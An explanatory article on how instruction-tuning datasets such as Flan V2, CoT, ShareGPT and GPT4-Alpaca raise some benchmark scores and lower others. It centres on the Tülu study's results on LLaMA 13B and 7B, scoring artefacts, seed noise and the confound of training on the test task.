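# Instruction-tuning datasets that help some benchmarks and hurt others

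## How instruction datasets are compared

A large language model begins as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a request with another request instead of a reply. Developers change this through instruction tuning, in which they train the base model further on an instruction dataset, a collection of prompts paired with the responses the model should learn to give.

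Well over a hundred instruction-tuning datasets are publicly available, and their effects differ. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the study that introduced the Tülu models, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained copies of one base model on twelve datasets and found that nearly every dataset raised some test scores and lowered others. How reliable such a finding is depends on how the training works, what the datasets contain and how the tests score responses.

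### Supervised fine-tuning

The usual method of instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the dataset's responses token by token. The training software joins each prompt and its response into one sequence of tokens, t₁, t₂ and so on. The model assigns a probability to every token given the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss:

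$$L = -\sum_{j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and Y for the positions of the response tokens. The sum leaves out the prompt tokens, which serve only as context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the model is meant to answer users rather than predict their questions, and that training on the prompts can lead it to memorise them.

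Suppose the prompt is "Name the largest planet." and the response is "Jupiter.", which splits into three tokens: the word, the full stop and a marker that ends the response. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.9), or about 1.02. Training raises the three probabilities. The loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true or useful, so training moves the model toward whatever the responses contain, including their tone, layout and length. Each response token counts equally, so a long response affects the weights more than a short one.

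The standard loss for instruction tuning leaves out the prompt tokens, but this convention may not be the best one. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens. The standard loss did not give the best average score in any of their 15 pairings of a base model with a dataset. Selection explains some of this, because the standard loss was one of 35 settings in each pairing and the researchers picked the best setting on the same benchmarks they reported.

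### The kinds of dataset

Wang and colleagues sorted their datasets by origin, and the sorting is still useful.

Researchers made the oldest kind of instruction dataset by taking existing test collections from language research and putting a written instruction in front of each item. Flan V2 and SuperNI were made this way, and their responses are short, averaging 31 tokens in Flan V2 and 39 in SuperNI. People wrote other datasets from scratch. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the 15,011 examples in Dolly, and volunteers wrote the conversations in Open Assistant 1 in many languages.

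In distilled datasets, a stronger model writes the responses and often the prompts too. Alpaca has 52,002 examples generated with OpenAI's Davinci-003. GPT4-Alpaca keeps Alpaca's prompts but replaces the responses with GPT-4's, which are about two and a half times as long on average (162 tokens versus 65). ShareGPT consists of chats with various AI systems that users posted publicly. Its responses average 358 tokens, more than eleven times the length of Flan V2's. Other datasets focus on one skill. Code-Alpaca covers programming, and CoT contains questions answered with a chain of thought, or reasoning steps written out before the final answer.

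These kinds of dataset overlap (Code-Alpaca is also distilled), and the balance among them has shifted since 2023. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a comparison platform from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers more than 120 datasets: 34% are for mathematics, 31% for code, and only about a fifth for general conversation. Its team found that most new open datasets rework older ones.

### The experiment

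Researchers compare instruction datasets by changing the training data and keeping everything else the same. They first pick a base model; Wang and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA for their main comparison. Because datasets come in different formats, researchers then convert them all to one, with markers that show where the user's text begins, where the assistant's text begins and where a response ends. The end marker later stops the model when it answers a test question.

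The experimenter then chooses one set of training settings to use for every dataset. In the Tülu study these were two epochs (full passes through the data), a learning rate of 0.00002 for models of this size and a limit of 2,048 tokens per example. The experimenter trains a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset alone, then tests these models and the original base model on the same benchmarks.

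The result is a table. Write S(d,b) for the score on benchmark b of the model trained on dataset d. The gain over base is then

$$G(d,b) = S(d,b) - S(\text{base},b)$$

and a negative value means that the dataset hurt. *OpenDataArena* uses the same quantity under the name "performance delta". An invented example with two datasets and two benchmarks:

| | Knowledge test | Maths test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
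| Base model | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Trained on dataset A | 48 | 12 | 30 |
| Trained on dataset B | 41 | 35 | 38 |

Dataset A has a gain of +8 on knowledge and −8 on maths, while dataset B has gains of +1 and +15. A's average gain is zero, which hides both changes. Subtracting the base score doesn't change how the datasets rank on any one benchmark, but the sign of the result shows whether training on a dataset improved on the base model.

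Whether a dataset appears to help or hurt a benchmark depends on the base model's score, which is hard to measure fairly. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses the chat format in training and testing, except when it tests the base model without worked examples. This is sensible because the base model was not trained on the format, but the measured gain then combines the effect of the data with the effect of a different prompt. Wang and colleagues made a similar allowance in their toxicity test, where they cut off the base model's output at the first line break but let the tuned models continue. They did not score the base model on open-ended chat, so the gain over base cannot be calculated there.

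### What the benchmarks require

Nine benchmarks recur in these comparisons. The descriptions below follow Wang and colleagues, except for IFEval, where they follow Chatterjee and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Task | Form of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level | One option | Share correct |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | A number, usually after written reasoning | Share correct, taking the last number in the response |
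| BBH | 23 hard reasoning tasks | A short answer, usually after written reasoning | Share that match the reference answer |
| TyDiQA | Questions in 11 languages, here with a passage that contains the answer | A short phrase in the question's language | F1, the overlap with the reference answer |
| HumanEval ("Codex-Eval" in the Tülu study) | 164 Python functions to complete from a description | Working code | pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works |
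| IFEval | Prompts with checkable demands, such as a minimum length | Text that obeys the demands | Share obeyed, which a program checks |
| AlpacaEval | 805 open-ended requests | A full chat reply | Win rate: how often a model judge (here GPT-4) prefers the reply to Davinci-003's |
| ToxiGen | Prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups | A continuation | Share that a classifier marks as toxic; lower is better |
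| TruthfulQA | 818 questions that invite common misconceptions | A short written answer | Share that classifiers mark as both truthful and informative |

The third column matters as much as the second, because a model can produce the right answer and still be marked wrong. On BBH with written reasoning, Wang and colleagues' script takes the first word after a fixed phrase that announces the answer. If the phrase is missing, it takes the whole response, which will rarely match. On GSM8K, a model that gives the right total and then adds a remark containing another number scores zero for that question. The worked examples in the prompt (eight for GSM8K, three for BBH, one for TyDiQA) show the expected form, but a model that has just been trained for two epochs on long chat replies or one-word labels may not follow it. AlpacaEval instead calls for a full reply, and its judge has biases related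 to length.

The same benchmark name can refer to different tests. For MMLU, Chatterjee and colleagues looked for the right option in the model's output. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write anything. A dataset that makes a model chatty could lower the first kind of MMLU score without affecting the second. The same paper also uses probabilities to score a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so that test cannot detect whether a model would dodge the question. Scores from different studies are therefore rarely comparable, and most useful comparisons are within a single study, where at least the scoring is constant.

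### What the design leaves uncontrolled

*OpenDataArena* describes the dataset as "the sole variable under investigation". All of these experiments are meant to isolate the effect of the dataset, but none does so completely.

Size is the most obvious difference between the datasets. Wang and colleagues cut two of their largest datasets down to 100,000 examples, but the twelve still ranged from 15,011 examples in Dolly to 210,311 in Baize, a set of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself. With two epochs of training on each dataset, the Baize model saw 14 times as many examples as the Dolly model. *OpenDataArena* uses three epochs for both a dataset of 800 examples and one of 1.25 million.

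Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape ...*, drew 1,000 random examples from each of ten datasets to keep differences in dataset size from affecting the comparison. This design is cleaner, but it doesn't show how the datasets compare at full size, which is how people usually use them. Datasets with the same number of examples can also provide different amounts of training. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 examples from each of four customer datasets at the AI company Baseten and report that the datasets still differed by a factor of 18 to 23 in response tokens per example.

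Any fixed number of epochs suits some datasets better than others. O'Neill and colleagues found that beyond about two epochs the models overfit, with loss on held-out examples rising again, and gradually lost their general ability to follow instructions. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the number, training for one epoch on their largest dataset and five on their smallest.

Learning rates raise the same difficulty. In the Baseten experiments, the best rate for full fine-tuning varied by a factor of about two across datasets, so using a single rate for all of them puts some at a slight disadvantage. *OpenDataArena* makes an exception to its single rate for datasets of long reasoning traces. On the base model Qwen2.5-7B, it trains on these datasets with ten times the usual learning rate and a limit of 32,768 tokens per example instead of 4,096. The longer limit makes sense because the shorter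 one would cut off many traces before they reached an answer. But comparisons between long-reasoning datasets and ordinary ones then reflect differences in both data and settings.

A training setting can greatly affect how two datasets compare. In experiments by Chatterjee and colleagues using the standard loss, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 63.7 after training on a sample of the Tülu 2 mixture (several datasets joined into one) and 53.2 after training on a cleaned version of Alpaca. With the best loss weights for each dataset, the averages were 64.7 and 64.0, which reduced the gap from 10.5 points to 0.7. This is the most extreme of their 15 pairings, and for most of the others the choice of loss changed the average far less.

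Scores also depend on the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration on Greek reasoning data three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of responses lacked the final line that the prompt requested, against 10% and 3% in the other two. They trained small add-on weights in a model with many specialised sub-networks, and the spread may be narrower in other setups. Other studies also found differences between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Dolly scored from 0.73 to 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed, the widest spread in that study. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed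 by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds per dataset, MMLU scores varied somewhat less between seeds than the measures of cognitive bias that were the paper's main concern.

A gap of twenty points between two datasets is therefore probably real, at least under the settings used, while a gap of two or three points from single runs is best treated as a tie. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, with noise as large as theirs, reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 training runs per configuration. *OpenDataArena*, which covers by far the most datasets of these comparisons, averages roughly five runs per dataset, split across three base models.

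## The Tülu study: twelve datasets on one base model

Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington made the first broad comparison of instruction datasets. They released it in June 2023 and published the final version at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference. They were responding to claims that small open chatbots had caught up with ChatGPT. That March, for example, the developers of the chatbot Vicuna had announced "90% ChatGPT quality", as scored by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues objected that most such claims were based on only a few tasks and relied mainly on scores from other models. Earlier comparisons of datasets, such as the QLoRA study of low-memory fine-tuning, had covered fewer datasets, models and tests.

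Their results supported the objection. Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ShareGPT conversations, which Vicuna's developers had also used. The model looked fairly close to ChatGPT on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 70.5% compared with ChatGPT's 83.6%, but it was often far behind on the other benchmarks. It scored 27.0 on GSM8K, where ChatGPT scored 76.0, and 34.1 on HumanEval, where ChatGPT scored 88.4.

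### The twelve datasets

A turn in this table is one user message with its reply, and lengths are average token counts.

| Dataset | Where the responses come from | Examples | Turns per example | Prompt length | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperNI | Existing research datasets | 96,913 | 1.0 | 291 | 39 |
| CoT | Existing research datasets, with human-written reasoning | 100,000 | 1.0 | 266 | 53 |
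| Flan V2 | Existing research datasets | 100,000 | 1.0 | 356 | 31 |
| Dolly | People, from scratch | 15,011 | 1.0 | 118 | 91 |
| Open Assistant 1 | People, from scratch | 34,795 | 1.6 | 35 | 213 |
| Self-instruct | The original GPT-3 | 82,439 | 1.0 | 42 | 29 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 68,478 | 1.0 | 108 | 24 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 52,002 | 1.0 | 28 | 65 |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 20,022 | 1.0 | 36 | 68 |
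| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4, on Alpaca's prompts | 52,002 | 1.0 | 28 | 162 |
| Baize | ChatGPT, talking to itself | 210,311 | 3.1 | 18 | 53 |
| ShareGPT | Various chat systems, on users' prompts | 168,864 | 3.2 | 71 | 358 |

The datasets differ more in total response tokens than in number of examples. Multiplying examples by response length gives at least 60 million response tokens for ShareGPT and about 1.4 million for Dolly, so two epochs on ShareGPT trained the model on roughly 44 times as many response tokens as two epochs on Dolly.

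The twelve datasets are also not fully independent of each other. The Flan V2 collection includes both SuperNI and CoT, although Wang and colleagues note that these make up only a small part of the 100,000 examples they drew from it. Code-Alpaca's creators used Alpaca's method. The twelve are best thought of as a few groups, each containing some closely related datasets.

### The scores on LLaMA 13B

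Meta had pretrained LLaMA 13B on one trillion tokens. The next table shows the score of each model trained from it, with the gain over the base model in brackets and the best score in each column in bold. The AlpacaEval column omits gains because the base model has no score on that benchmark.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval (pass@10) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
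| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| SuperNI | 49.7 (+7.4) | 4.0 (−10.5) | 4.5 (−34.8) | **50.2** (+7.0) | 12.9 (−15.7) | 4.2 |
| CoT | 44.2 (+1.9) | **40.0** (+25.5) | **41.9** (+2.6) | 47.8 (+4.6) | 23.7 (−4.9) | 6.0 |
| Flan V2 | **50.6** (+8.3) | 20.0 (+5.5) | 40.8 (+1.5) | 47.2 (+4.0) | 16.8 (−11.8) | 3.2 |
| Dolly | 45.6 (+3.3) | 18.0 (+3.5) | 28.4 (−10.9) | 46.5 (+3.3) | 31.0 (+2.4) | 13.7 |
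| Open Assistant 1 | 43.3 (+1.0) | 15.0 (+0.5) | 39.6 (+0.3) | 33.4 (−9.8) | 31.9 (+3.3) | 58.1 |
| Self-instruct | 30.4 (−11.9) | 11.0 (−3.5) | 30.7 (−8.6) | 41.3 (−1.9) | 12.5 (−16.1) | 5.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 (+4.1) | 8.0 (−6.5) | 33.7 (−5.6) | 40.9 (−2.3) | 23.9 (−4.7) | 8.4 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 (+2.7) | 9.5 (−5.0) | 36.6 (−2.7) | 31.1 (−12.1) | 29.9 (+1.3) | 21.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 (+0.2) | 13.5 (−1.0) | 35.6 (−3.7) | 38.9 (−4.3) | 34.2 (+5.6) | 15.8 |
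| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 (+4.6) | 16.5 (+2.0) | 38.8 (−0.5) | 23.5 (−19.7) | **36.6** (+8.0) | 63.1 |
| Baize | 43.7 (+1.4) | 10.0 (−4.5) | 38.7 (−0.6) | 33.6 (−9.6) | 28.7 (+0.1) | 21.9 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 (+7.0) | 27.0 (+12.5) | 40.4 (+1.1) | 30.5 (−12.7) | 34.1 (+5.5) | **70.5** |

Wang and colleagues conclude from these scores that no dataset is best at everything. Five different datasets lead the six columns, and only CoT leads two. A dataset can also be best in one column and last, or nearly last, in another. For example, Flan V2 has the highest MMLU score and the lowest win rate on AlpacaEval.

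No dataset beats the base model, LLaMA 13B, on all five benchmarks where the base model has a score. CoT, Flan V2, Dolly, Open Assistant 1 and ShareGPT each beat it on four. CoT and Flan V2 fall short on code, Dolly on BBH, and Open Assistant 1 and ShareGPT on TyDiQA. Self-instruct lowers all five scores.

Wang and colleagues also write that most of the datasets lower GSM8K and TyDiQA scores. In the table, eight of the twelve datasets lower the TyDiQA score, but only six lower the GSM8K score. Eight also lower the BBH score, so BBH fits that description better than GSM8K does.

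The study's cleanest comparison is between Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, which use the same prompts. Replacing Davinci-003's responses with those of GPT-4, a stronger model, raised five of the six scores, including HumanEval by 6.7 points and AlpacaEval by 41.2. It lowered TyDiQA by 7.6 points, making the multilingual loss worse. The same five scores also rose, and TyDiQA fell, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

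### Code-Alpaca and the two measures of code

GPT4-Alpaca, a general dataset, gives a higher HumanEval score than Code-Alpaca (36.6 versus 34.2), even though Code-Alpaca consists of programming tasks. Code-Alpaca raises HumanEval by 5.6 points, and ShareGPT nearly matches it at 34.1.

That ordering depends on the choice of pass@10 over pass@1. Evaluators usually estimate pass@k by drawing more than k attempts. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the standard formula for one problem, where n is the number of attempts and c the number that pass:

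$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. For example, a model that solves a problem in 2 of 20 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.10 but a pass@10 of about 0.76. A model that occasionally finds a solution can do well on pass@10 even if a user who asks once will usually get broken code. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the attempts are. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for pass@10 and 0.1 for pass@1.

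Code-Alpaca is the only one of the twelve datasets that raised LLaMA 13B's pass@1 score, which measures how often it writes working code on the first try, though it isn't the best dataset for code in the main table. It raised the score from 16.2 to 21.3, while every other dataset lowered it. Open Assistant 1 and ShareGPT lowered it by only 0.1, and GPT4-Alpaca, which has the highest pass@10 score, lowered it to 15.1.

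### Other versions of the same tests

The study's appendix has a second version of every benchmark except AlpacaEval. The counts below are for the 13B models.

| Benchmark | Main version | Datasets that raise / lower it | Second version | Datasets that raise / lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | No worked examples | 11 / 1 | Five worked examples | 5 / 7 |
| GSM8K | Written reasoning | 6 / 6 | Answer only | 2 / 8 (two ties) |
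| BBH | Written reasoning | 4 / 8 | Answer only | 5 / 7 |
| TyDiQA | Passage supplied | 4 / 8 | No passage | 1 / 11 |
| HumanEval | pass@10 | 7 / 5 | pass@1 | 1 / 11 |
| Total | | 32 / 28 | | 14 / 44 |

Gains slightly outnumber losses in the main versions, but losses outnumber gains three to one in the second versions. Many of these differences are tiny, and some of the second versions were so hard for LLaMA 13B that they reveal little about the datasets. For example, the base model solved only 7% of the GSM8K problems without written reasoning. Still, a reader who saw only the second set of scores would think much less of instruction tuning.

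The most surprising results are on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Nearly every dataset raises the score when the prompt contains no worked examples. Five examples raise the base model from 42.3 to 46.4, and most of the tuned models then score below it. Open Assistant 1 gains 1.0 point over the base model without examples but loses 9.7 with five. Some of the usual MMLU gain therefore probably comes from familiarity with the question format, which a base model can also pick up from a few examples. Flan V2 and SuperNI still gain 4.8 and 3.9 points with five examples.

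BBH has the widest gaps between scores with and without written reasoning. Training on ShareGPT raises the base model's score by 1.1 points with written reasoning and lowers it by 14.0 without. The 7B model trained on SuperNI scores 37.4 when it gives only an answer and 3.3 when the prompt calls for reasoning first. A drop that large suggests a problem with the form of the responses more than a loss of reasoning ability.

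### Differences too small to trust

Some of the score changes on GSM8K amount to only a few problems. To save time, Wang and colleagues tested on a random 200 of its 1,319 problems, which they say gave results similar to the full set. Each problem is therefore worth half a point, so Open Assistant 1's gain of 0.5 is one extra problem solved, Code-Alpaca's loss of 1.0 is two fewer, and GPT4-Alpaca's gain of 2.0 is four more.

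For a model that solves a share p of the problems in a test of n problems, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

With p = 0.145 and n = 200, the standard error for the base model is about 2.5 points. The error on a difference between two models is larger, so luck in the choice of problems could plausibly explain a gap smaller than roughly 6 to 7 points. This threshold treats the two scores as independent, but all the models answered the same problems, so the true threshold is probably somewhat lower. Of the six losses on GSM8K, only SuperNI's is clearly above the threshold, and Unnatural Instructions' is borderline. CoT's gain of 25.5 points is far above it.

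HumanEval has 164 problems, so its scores are about as noisy. The 2.4-point gap between GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca on pass@10 amounts to about four problems. AlpacaEval is more precise because it has 805 prompts, and ShareGPT's 7.4-point lead over GPT4-Alpaca is larger than sampling error would explain, regardless of how good a judge GPT-4 is.

There is also a more direct check. The first version of the paper has a full table for the same twelve datasets, and many of its scores differ from the final ones. On MMLU no 13B score moved by more than 0.3, which suggests that Wang and colleagues retested the same trained models instead of training new ones. Other scores moved much more:

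| Benchmark | Base model, first version | Base model, final version | Largest change for a tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.5 | 42.3 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K | 14.0 | 14.5 | 11.0 (ShareGPT) |
| BBH | 36.9 | 39.3 | 2.9 (CoT) |
| TyDiQA | 47.4 | 43.2 | 4.9 (Open Assistant 1) |
| HumanEval (pass@10) | 26.6 | 28.6 | 4.1 (GPT4-Alpaca) |

The base model's TyDiQA score fell by 4.2 points between the two versions. The model had no additional training, so the drop came entirely from how the test was run or scored. That drop was enough to make Dolly's effect change from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.3, even though the Dolly model's score barely moved, from 46.8 to 46.5.

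Of the large gains, ShareGPT's gain on GSM8K is the only one I would not rely on, because it was 12.5 points in the final version but only 2.0 in the first.

A difference of 12.5 points would normally be too large to attribute to sampling error, but the 7B model trained on the same conversations lost half a point. SuperNI has a similar oddity on BBH without written reasoning, where its 13B score fell from 38.3 in the first version to 9.4 in the final one, while its 7B score stayed near 38.

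Neither version measures the noise from training. Wang and colleagues give one set of scores per model and describe no repeated runs with different seeds, so the variation between seeds that later studies found adds to the uncertainty described above.

### The same datasets on LLaMA 7B

Wang and colleagues also trained models from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which is the closest thing to a replication. Of the 60 gains and losses, 53 have the same sign at both sizes. HumanEval is the most consistent benchmark, with all twelve signs the same on pass@10. Losses are a little more common at 7B on the two benchmarks that the researchers single out. Eight datasets lower GSM8K scores and nine lower TyDiQA scores, so the phrase "most datasets" is accurate for the smaller model.

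Some of the exceptions are large. CoT raises TyDiQA by 4.6 points at 13B but lowers it by 2.1 at 7B. Self-instruct lowers MMLU by 11.9 points at 13B but raises it by 4.1 at 7B, so the larger model ends up with the lower score (30.4 against 35.6). Without a repeat run, it is impossible to tell whether this is a real effect of size or one bad training run.

The winners are less stable than the signs:

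| Benchmark | Winner at 13B | Runner-up at 13B | Winner at 13B, first version | Winner at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Flan V2 (50.6) | SuperNI (49.7) | Flan V2 | Flan V2 |
| GSM8K | CoT (40.0) | ShareGPT (27.0) | CoT | CoT |
| BBH | CoT (41.9) | Flan V2 (40.8) | ShareGPT | Flan V2 |
| TyDiQA | SuperNI (50.2) | CoT (47.8) | CoT | SuperNI |
| HumanEval (pass@10) | GPT4-Alpaca (36.6) | Code-Alpaca (34.2) | Code-Alpaca | Code-Alpaca |
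| AlpacaEval | ShareGPT (70.5) | GPT4-Alpaca (63.1) | ShareGPT | ShareGPT |

The first version used AlpacaFarm, an earlier system with the same prompts, for the last row. Three of the six winners changed between versions, and in each of those columns the final margin is under 2.5 points. CoT can fairly be called the best of these datasets for grade-school maths, and ShareGPT the best when GPT-4 is the judge. For BBH, TyDiQA and code, the top two or three datasets are better treated as tied.

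The main finding holds for fewer datasets if only changes of at least five points count. Four of the twelve then help some benchmarks and hurt others: SuperNI, Flan V2, GPT4-Alpaca and ShareGPT. All four do so in both versions of the 13B results and at 7B. CoT narrowly misses the threshold, gaining 25.5 points on GSM8K and losing 4.9 on HumanEval. For the other seven, either the large changes all go in one direction or the only evidence of a trade-off is small differences.

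### Gaps in coverage and the age of the models

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test summarisation or conversations of several turns. Examples in Baize and ShareGPT average more than three turns, but none of the tests measure what models might have learned from the extra turns. The researchers also trained only the two smaller LLaMA models on each of the twelve datasets. They trained the larger LLaMA models only on mixtures and ShareGPT, and the other base models only on mixtures. The single-dataset results therefore come from one model family.

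Newer models have long since superseded that family. By December 2023, *Camels in a changing climate* (Ivison, 2023) was describing better base models, better datasets and new training methods that had appeared since the first Tülu release. The final version of the Tülu paper includes an early example, LLaMA-2, which Meta pretrained on twice as many tokens. Without instruction tuning, LLaMA-2 13B scored 52.0 on MMLU, 48.9 on BBH and 56.5 on TyDiQA, higher than any of the twelve models trained from the original LLaMA 13B. GSM8K and HumanEval were the only benchmarks on which any of those twelve models beat the untuned LLaMA-2 13B.

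## Why a dataset raises one score and lowers another

Wang and colleagues offered three hypotheses to explain their scores. They attributed the large gains in maths and code to practice, because CoT and Code-Alpaca are full of those tasks. They attributed the losses on GSM8K and TyDiQA to forgetting, because most of the datasets contain little written reasoning and little text in languages other than English. They attributed Self-instruct's losses to poor responses. A fourth possibility is that training changes the form of a model's answers, so the scoring script marks right answers wrong.

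These explanations predict different things, and the study's own appendix holds much of the evidence for choosing among them.

### Practice in the skill tested

Training on CoT makes a model more likely to write out reasoning steps in response to any question, which raises its score on GSM8K. LLaMA 13B's GSM8K score rose from 14.5 to 40.0 after this training.

If practice is the cause, the gain should be largest where the test calls for what the model practised, and it is. Training on CoT gave the same model 51 more correct answers out of 200 with written reasoning, but only 11 more (from 7.0% to 12.5%) when the prompt asked for the final number alone.

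Training on a dataset may teach the model a new skill, or it may draw out an ability the model already had from pretraining. In the Tülu study, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B and LLaMA-2 7B on the same mixture of seven datasets, which included CoT. Their GSM8K scores rose from 10.0 to 25.0 for LLaMA and from 12.0 to 37.0 for LLaMA-2. Because the examples were identical, the 12-point gap after training must come mostly from a difference in pretraining that the base scores barely showed (LLaMA-2 saw twice as many tokens). LLaMA-2 may already have had more of the skill, or it may have learned faster from the same examples.

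*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test while training a model. This differs from contamination, where the training data contains the test's own questions or answers. For example, developers can train a model extensively on multiple-choice questions without including any from MMLU.

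They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

A is accuracy, C is the computation spent on pretraining, r is the score from random guessing, and c_e is the amount of computation at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The researchers chose that date because developers began in late 2023 to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with equal computation, which was more than 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

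They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

On MMLU, practice seems mainly to draw out what a model already knows. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rescored the benchmark without listing the options, by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. The newer models' advantage disappeared, so they were better at multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage under the probability method but gained a large one when the researchers turned the same questions into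 multiple choice. Memorising the test questions would not easily explain an advantage that depends on their format.

Before fine-tuning, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about the scale of Pythia 410M. Questions from other benchmarks seem unlikely to have taught so small a model much about MMLU's 57 subjects, so some of the knowledge was probably there already.

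The case is weaker for GSM8K. The researchers' maths data contained about 200 million tokens, enough to teach real methods, and they had no equivalent of the probability test. The CoT dataset is much smaller, with about 5 million response tokens, so it is less likely to have taught LLaMA arithmetic from scratch. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also point out that many instruction datasets contain or derive from the training portions of benchmarks. Such data closely resembles the test questions, so a gain of 25.5 points on GSM8K may overstate the gain on other maths problems.

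In the Tülu study, Flan V2 and SuperNI kept part of their MMLU gain even when the prompt had five worked examples. This remaining gain may also come from practice at short, closed questions rather than from new knowledge, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the advantage from practice persisted with five worked examples.

### The form of the answer

Supervised fine-tuning also changes the length and layout of a model's answers, so the scoring script may no longer handle them correctly. If a score drops for this reason, changing the test's format while keeping its questions should change the score a great deal.

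SuperNI, with its short responses, is the most dramatic case in the Tülu study:

| BBH score | Answer only | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| LLaMA 7B, trained on SuperNI | 37.4 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA 13B, untuned | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| LLaMA 13B, trained on SuperNI | 9.4 | 4.5 |

Learning to skip the reasoning and give a bare answer probably doesn't explain the 7B model's score of 3.3. When a response lacks the phrase "So the answer is", the script compares the whole response with the reference, so a correct bare answer would still match. If the 7B model were giving bare answers, it would score close to its 37.4.

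Reasoning in full but badly wouldn't explain the score of 3.3 either, because even a model that reasons poorly scores much higher when its answers have the right form. Untuned Pythia 6.9B, which is barely above guessing on MMLU, scores 28.1 on BBH with written reasoning.

The remaining explanation is that the model writes something the script cannot parse. It might start to reason and stop after a sentence, or it might give the answer without the expected phrase. GSM8K helps distinguish these two cases because its script takes the last number and needs no phrase. On GSM8K, the 13B model trained on SuperNI scores 4.0 with written reasoning and 2.5 without, a difference of three problems. The untuned model scores 14.5 with reasoning and 7.0 without. Asking the SuperNI model to reason hardly helps it, which suggests that it writes too little reasoning to be useful.

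So both things probably happen. If the model writes one step and then ends its response, the last number on GSM8K is an intermediate result, and on BBH the phrase the script looks for never appears, so the script also misses answers that the model could have given directly. This is an inference from scores, and reading a few dozen responses would confirm or refute it.

The final 13B scores alone do not show whether the model lost reasoning ability, because its answer-only score collapsed too. But the paper's first version reported an answer-only score of 38.3, probably for the same trained model. If it was the same model, the drop must come from the testing, since retesting a model cannot remove an ability. At both sizes, the collapse on BBH is better evidence about the form of a SuperNI-trained model's answers than about its ability to reason.

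Short training responses alone do not cause this collapse. Flan V2, Self-instruct and Unnatural Instructions all have shorter responses than SuperNI on average, yet models trained on them all score above 30 on BBH with written reasoning. Flan V2 includes some examples from CoT, which may be enough to preserve the form of written reasoning, but no similar explanation is evident for the other two. Some more specific property of SuperNI must be responsible.

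ShareGPT, with its long responses, has the opposite problem. The 7B model trained on it falls from 32.2 to 9.7 on BBH when the test requires only an answer, presumably because the model writes out an explanation instead.

Learning the expected answer format can also raise a score. Untuned OPT 6.7B and Pythia 6.9B both score 0.0 on the answer-only version of BBH. After training on the seven-dataset mixture, they score 30.6 and 31.7. But Pythia already scored 28.1 before tuning when it wrote out its reasoning, so it could get many of these questions right, and most of its answer-only gain probably comes from learning the format.

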